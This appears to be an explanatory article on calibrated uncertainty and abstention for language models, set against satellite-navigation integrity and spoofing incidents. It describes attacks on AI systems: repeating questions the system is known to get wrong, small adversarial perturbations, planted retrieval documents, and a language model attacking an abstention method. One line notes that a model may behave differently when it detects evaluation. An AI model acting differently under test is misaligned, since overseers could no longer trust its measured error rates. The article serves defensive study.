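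Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

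Their remedy converts each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier learns to distinguish calibration questions from new ones, and the method turns its output into weights. An extreme weight on a new question could put every answer in the prediction set, so they replace that weight with the largest one in the calibration set. The method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had failed badly, while the prediction sets grew only modestly.

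However, the remedy does not strictly guarantee 90% coverage. Coverage can fall short, and the size of the shortfall depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects, which nobody can measure without labelled answers in the new subject. The method also needs a batch of new questions before it can calculate the weights.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods for detecting false statements by language models under different mixtures of cases. Ordinary conformal prediction roughly matched its target on average, but its results varied more across mixtures than those of a method designed for such changes.

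### When the model's settings change

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran a trained model. They varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how even the model's probabilities are.

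A change in temperature alone can make the set miss the true answer. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 produced a rule to keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. The model gives one answer 0.6 and another 0.4, so the set contains both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.69 and 0.31. The set now leaves out the second answer, which might be the true one.

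Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to about seven billion parameters at three levels of precision and four temperatures. The table gives their average coverage on MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, against a target of 90%.

| Settings used for calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The same settings | 90.2% |
| All 12 combinations pooled | 68.6% |
| A different combination, on average | 63.9% |
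| The worst combination for each model | 50.8% |

The loss of coverage varied widely between tasks and models. On one classification task, with precision fixed and results averaged over temperatures, worst-case coverage ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Some changes of settings raised coverage above the target, so engineers can't predict the effect from the settings alone.

Pooling the 12 combinations is a form of average risk, and it left these models far below the target coverage in one combination. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried calibrating each combination separately and using the most cautious of the 12 thresholds, which is closer to specific risk. This restored the target coverage in nearly every case but produced larger sets.

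*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found a similar problem with abstention. It set thresholds for a small Qwen3 model with *Learn then Test*, using ordinary and altered calibration data together, then ran 27 tests in changed conditions. With a 10% limit, the error rate among the answers averaged 7.5% but exceeded the limit in 8 of the 27 tests. A variant that used a different threshold for unfamiliar inputs never exceeded a 5% limit, but only because it answered nothing.

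A model update can break exchangeability in the same way, which is another reason to retest a threshold after each one.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed threshold with one that responds to recent errors. At each step *t*, the method builds its prediction set with a working error rate αₜ in place of the target α. It then checks the true answer and updates the rate:

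αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

After *T* cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*).

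This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. If the working rate falls below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the difference between the allowed and actual numbers of misses, so that difference can't grow without limit.

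Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices. A fixed error rate led to long periods of poor coverage for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by only about as much as chance alone would produce.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) rightly calls this a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. It also takes effect slowly. With the settings above and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

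If the method used the navigation target of 10⁻⁷, one miss would lower the working rate to about −0.005, and each success would then raise it by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The system would therefore have to include every possible answer for the next ten million cases. That would bring the average back to its target, but it would not help the person who relied on the wrong answer.

The method needs the true answer after every case. A forecaster learns by the next day how much a stock moved, but a company rarely finds out whether each answer from its AI system was right. If its staff graded 1 answer in 100, the company would need a million questions to collect 10,000 graded answers.

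### Preparing for changes in advance

Navigation engineers can't wait for errors to accumulate, so they build a threat model, which lists credible disturbances and a range of severity for each. They make the error bound large enough to cover the worst case in the list, even if the monitors don't detect it. In the ground-based system, the standard figure for how quickly the ionospheric delay changes with distance is 6.4 millimetres per kilometre before any extra allowance for storms, while the typical value is 1 to 2.

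A company can apply the same idea to a language model by using the most cautious threshold from a list of settings. This suits temperature and precision because the company can list the settings it uses and test each one. It could add languages and subjects to the list if it had enough labelled questions for each.

Navigation engineers can search a whole range of ionospheric disturbances for the worst case. With an AI system, good coverage on French tax questions doesn't show how it will do on German patent questions, so the company has to test it on those separately or have it abstain.

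## What happens when someone causes the errors deliberately?

An attacker can cause a navigation receiver or an AI system to make serious errors that its usual checks don't detect. Protection levels and calibrated thresholds depend on how often errors occur by accident, which is a poor guide once someone chooses when and where they occur. A few guarantees for AI still hold under attack, but they either assume the attacker can change an input only slightly or limit only the average error rate over many thousands of questions.

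### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio interference, so receivers lose track of them. Spoofing imitates the signals, so receivers compute a false position or time. According to EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026), no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but they may take longer to notice spoofing, which EASA therefore considers the greater risk.

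A jammed receiver normally fails safely, because the pilot loses the service but isn't misled. In November 2026, a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb away after GPS interference, then landed on time from another direction (Katola, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, 2026). The same month, a Ryanair flight with 180 passengers couldn't land at Iași in Romania and ended up back in Italy (Știrile ProTV, *Un avion Ryanair care venea din Italia nu a putut ateriza*, 2026).

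Spoofing can pass the receiver's consistency test. A spoofer transmits the signals that a receiver at some false position would get from each satellite. The imitations all travel the same path from the transmitter to the aircraft, so they arrive with the same extra delay. The receiver's clock estimate absorbs that delay, and the false position fits the measurements well because the error has the form *Gδ*, which leaves no residual. The test can still detect the attack if some genuine signals get through, for example if the attacker imitates GPS but not Galileo and the receiver compares the two.

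ARAIM's fault probabilities don't cover spoofing either, because they come from records of failing clocks and operators' mistakes. ARAIM typically gives a constellation-wide fault a probability of 1 in 10,000. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) put the number of spoofed flights at about 1,500 a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. The August figure is about one in 70 of the roughly 104,000 commercial flights worldwide each day.

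Adding a realistic probability of spoofing to the fault list would make the receiver always abstain. If every signal is false, the receiver has no sound subset of satellites to compare with the full solution. It would have to subtract the whole probability from its risk budget of about one in ten million, and the probability is larger than the budget.

According to ICAO's *Updates on GNSS RFI matters and its future management*, earlier aviation guidance offered no specific protection against spoofing because it was then difficult to carry out and experts expected normal procedures to detect it. By 2024, an ICAO conference was calling for action against a growing threat.

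### The scale of interference

Reports of jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose 193%, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. IATA's estimate of GPS losses rose from 31 per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025, as The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) reports. Interference is much worse in some regions. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that it had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of the region's flights, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025).

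EASA (2026) listed 43 affected regions of airspace, from Helsinki to Bangkok, for the week to 25 November 2026. EASA looks for jamming using a number that aircraft broadcast to show how uncertain their position is. The number runs from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 37 kilometres, to 11, for 7.5 metres or less. If many aircraft in one area broadcast low numbers after a period of high ones, EASA infers that someone may be jamming.

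This method is less suited to detecting spoofing, because a deceived receiver can broadcast a high number. EASA therefore also looks for successive positions that would require an impossible speed. A false position that moved gradually would pass that test too.

### A flight to Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 with 96 passengers was flying from London to Bacău in Romania. At 23:32 UTC, the crew received alerts about both GPS receivers. At 23:45, controllers told them that their radar position didn't match the one shown in the cockpit, according to Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*.

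When the crew checked the navigation display, it showed high accuracy, with an estimated error of 0.30 nautical miles against a permitted 1.0, according to the Romanian investigators quoted in Vulcan (2026), *Atac de tip GPS spoofing asupra unui avion Dan Air*. Radar put the aircraft 3.5 to 4 nautical miles east of its normal path, at least 11 times the estimated error. An accuracy estimate isn't a protection level, but this one gave the crew the same kind of false assurance as a misleading protection level would.

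The runway at Bacău has an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft along radio beams from the ground. *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that the crew was trying to reach those beams when a terrain warning sounded, with the aircraft 145 metres above the ground. The crew climbed, asked controllers for directions and landed safely at 00:20.

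Dan Air's own investigation identified spoofing as the main cause and also blamed fatigue, trust in GPS and confirmation bias. These are still the airline's findings, because Romania's investigators have published only an interim statement. The crew had been warned twice, 23 and 10 minutes before the terrain alert, but the display made the position look reliable. A system that shows high confidence soon after a warning can lead people to disregard the warning.

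### What each defence can detect

Signal authentication adds a cryptographic code to a satellite's data. A receiver can verify the code, but a spoofer can't forge it. Galileo already broadcasts such codes. The codes let a receiver detect invented data, but a spoofer can still record a genuine signal and replay it with its valid code. The replayed signal arrives late, so the receiver measures the wrong distance. Authentication also can't detect an operator's mistake. The wrong orbits that GLONASS broadcast in 2014 would have passed an authentication check because they came from the real satellites.

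An antenna with several elements can help detect imitation signals by measuring the direction each signal comes from. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while imitations from a single transmitter all arrive from one direction. This check works even when the measured distances agree perfectly, although an attacker with several transmitters would be harder to detect. The same kind of antenna can resist jamming by becoming less sensitive in the jammer's direction.

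Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without radio signals. If the position calculated from satellite signals jumps 7 kilometres in a second and the sensors record no such movement, the position is false. But an airliner's inertial position typically drifts by a kilometre or two an hour, so it can't expose a false position that moves away from the true one more slowly than that.

Many aircraft use GPS to correct the inertial position, so a spoofer can also corrupt the position that should reveal the attack. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, advises crews to switch off this combined mode where they can and to set the aircraft's clock to run independently of GPS.

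EASA's bulletin asks crews to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons, compare GPS time with another clock and listen closely to controllers. These checks can reveal any discrepancy large enough to notice, but they depend on working ground equipment and on people acting in time. The equipment can fail too. In August 2026, the crew of a French Bee A350 encountered jamming over the Red Sea, then found errors in the distances from ground beacons during the descent and landed by eye. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* describes an ongoing investigation.

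Spoofing can also disable the warning that comes after all these checks have failed. In a summary published by ICAO, the workgroup's greatest concern was that ground proximity warnings don't work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS has returned. EASA reports that false alerts have led pilots to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. A crew that has had several false alerts may hesitate over a real one, like the warning at Bacău.

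### Confident errors on purpose

The simplest attack on an AI system is to repeat a question it already gets wrong, without altering any input. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong, for a selective risk of 1%. Someone who finds one of those 100 questions and asks it a thousand times could get a thousand wrong answers, all above the confidence threshold. The calibration was correct for ordinary questions, but the attacker's questions aren't exchangeable with them.

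An attacker can also alter an input to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Researchers have repeatedly shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. A rule to abstain below 95% confidence won't catch an altered image that scores 99%.

Planted documents are closer to spoofing. A system that answers from retrieved documents can check whether a document supports its answer, but a planted false document will pass that check, and copies on several websites will agree with it. None of the three monitored faults in the invented risk budget covers this case, because the system found a relevant document and read it correctly. If one planted document affected a question that made up 1% of all questions asked, the risk would be ten times the whole budget of 0.1%.

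A company could accept only documents digitally signed by a known publisher. As with satellite signals, a valid signature would show where the document came from but not whether its contents were true.

A trained model can also undermine its own calibration. Unlike a satellite, it may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, so its error rate in tests may not match its error rate in use.

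### When the attacker can make only small changes

Robust conformal prediction extends the usual guarantee to altered inputs, provided there is a limit on how far the attacker can change them. Suppose no permitted change can raise the score of the true answer by more than *M*. The engineers calibrate on unaltered examples as before, then keep every answer whose score is at most

*q̂* + *M*.

If the true answer's score was at most *q̂* before the attack, it is at most *q̂* + *M* afterwards, so the set still contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α.

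In the earlier example with animal photographs, *q̂* was 0.8. If an attacker can change each probability by at most *M* = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the set contains every animal with a probability of at least 0.1 instead of 0.2. For a photograph that the model rates as fox 0.80, dog 0.15 and cat 0.05, the ordinary set is {fox} and the robust set is {fox, dog}. A system that acts only on single-answer sets would now abstain. If *M* were 0.2, every set would contain every animal.

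The hard part is finding *M*. Trying many attacks gives only a lower bound, because an untried one may do more damage. One way to prove an upper bound is to average the model's output over many randomly disturbed copies of the input, which limits how much a small change to the input can affect the average. This takes extra computation and can make the model less accurate.

The guarantee also depends on a meaningful measure of how large a change is. Engineers can limit the change in each pixel of an image, but adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, and a planted document is a large change. It also assumes that the original inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantee doesn't protect against someone who chooses which questions to ask.

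### When the attacker chooses the questions

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. Their method adjusts the confidence threshold as users rate the answers:

1. The method draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. The model answers if its confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise.
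3. If it answers, the user marks the answer as right or wrong.
4. The method lowers the weight of thresholds that would have done badly.

Before rescaling, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, λ for a wrong one and 1 + λα for an abstention, where α is the target error rate. By Chow's rule, the system should then answer when its chance of error is below α + 1/λ. The researchers set λ to the square root of the number of questions, so for 30,000 questions and a target of 5%, the cutoff is about 5.6%.

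One rating gives information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.7, it would have given the same answer and received the same rating at any threshold up to 0.7. If it abstains at that confidence, it would also have abstained at any threshold above 0.7. This method needs only a thumbs up or down on the answers given, unlike the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès.

The attacker may choose each question and its correct answer after seeing everything the system has done so far, but can't know which threshold the method is about to draw. Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of wrong answers exceeds α times the number of answers by at most a limited amount. As a share of all *T* questions, the main term of that limit is

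4√(ln *H* / *T*),

where *H* is the number of candidate thresholds.

This margin shrinks slowly as the number of questions grows. If the system answers 60% of 30,000 questions, the full formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that its selective risk is at most about 12 percentage points above the target. For a 5% target, that limit is about 17%. After a million questions, it is about 7%. Reducing the margin to one in ten million would take more than 10¹⁶ questions.

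Actual error rates were much closer to the targets. In one test, a language model attacked GPT-5.4 over 15,000 questions. The attacker began with only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often and reduced the error rate. It then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The selective risk stayed below the 20% target. This attacker may have been weaker than a determined person, but the theorem covers any strategy that meets its assumptions.

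The theorem assumes that users' ratings are correct. If attackers approve wrong answers, the theorem bounds the rate of bad ratings but not the rate of actual errors. In the main experiments, a smaller model supplied the ratings, and it agreed with people on about 92% of a sample of answers.

The limit also applies only to the series of questions as a whole. The researchers set a target of 10% and mixed an easier set of questions with a harder one. Errors on the harder set stayed at about 16% to 21% of answers, whatever the mixture. The overall selective risk was 7% to 8% when the harder set made up a fifth of the questions, and 11% to 14% when it made up four fifths.

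An attacker could exploit an error target that is averaged over all answers. With a 5% target and 10,000 answers, 500 errors meet the target, even if all of them reach the same customer. The attacker could also ask hard questions until the system abstains for everyone who shares its threshold. Like jamming, this would deny people service without giving them false answers.
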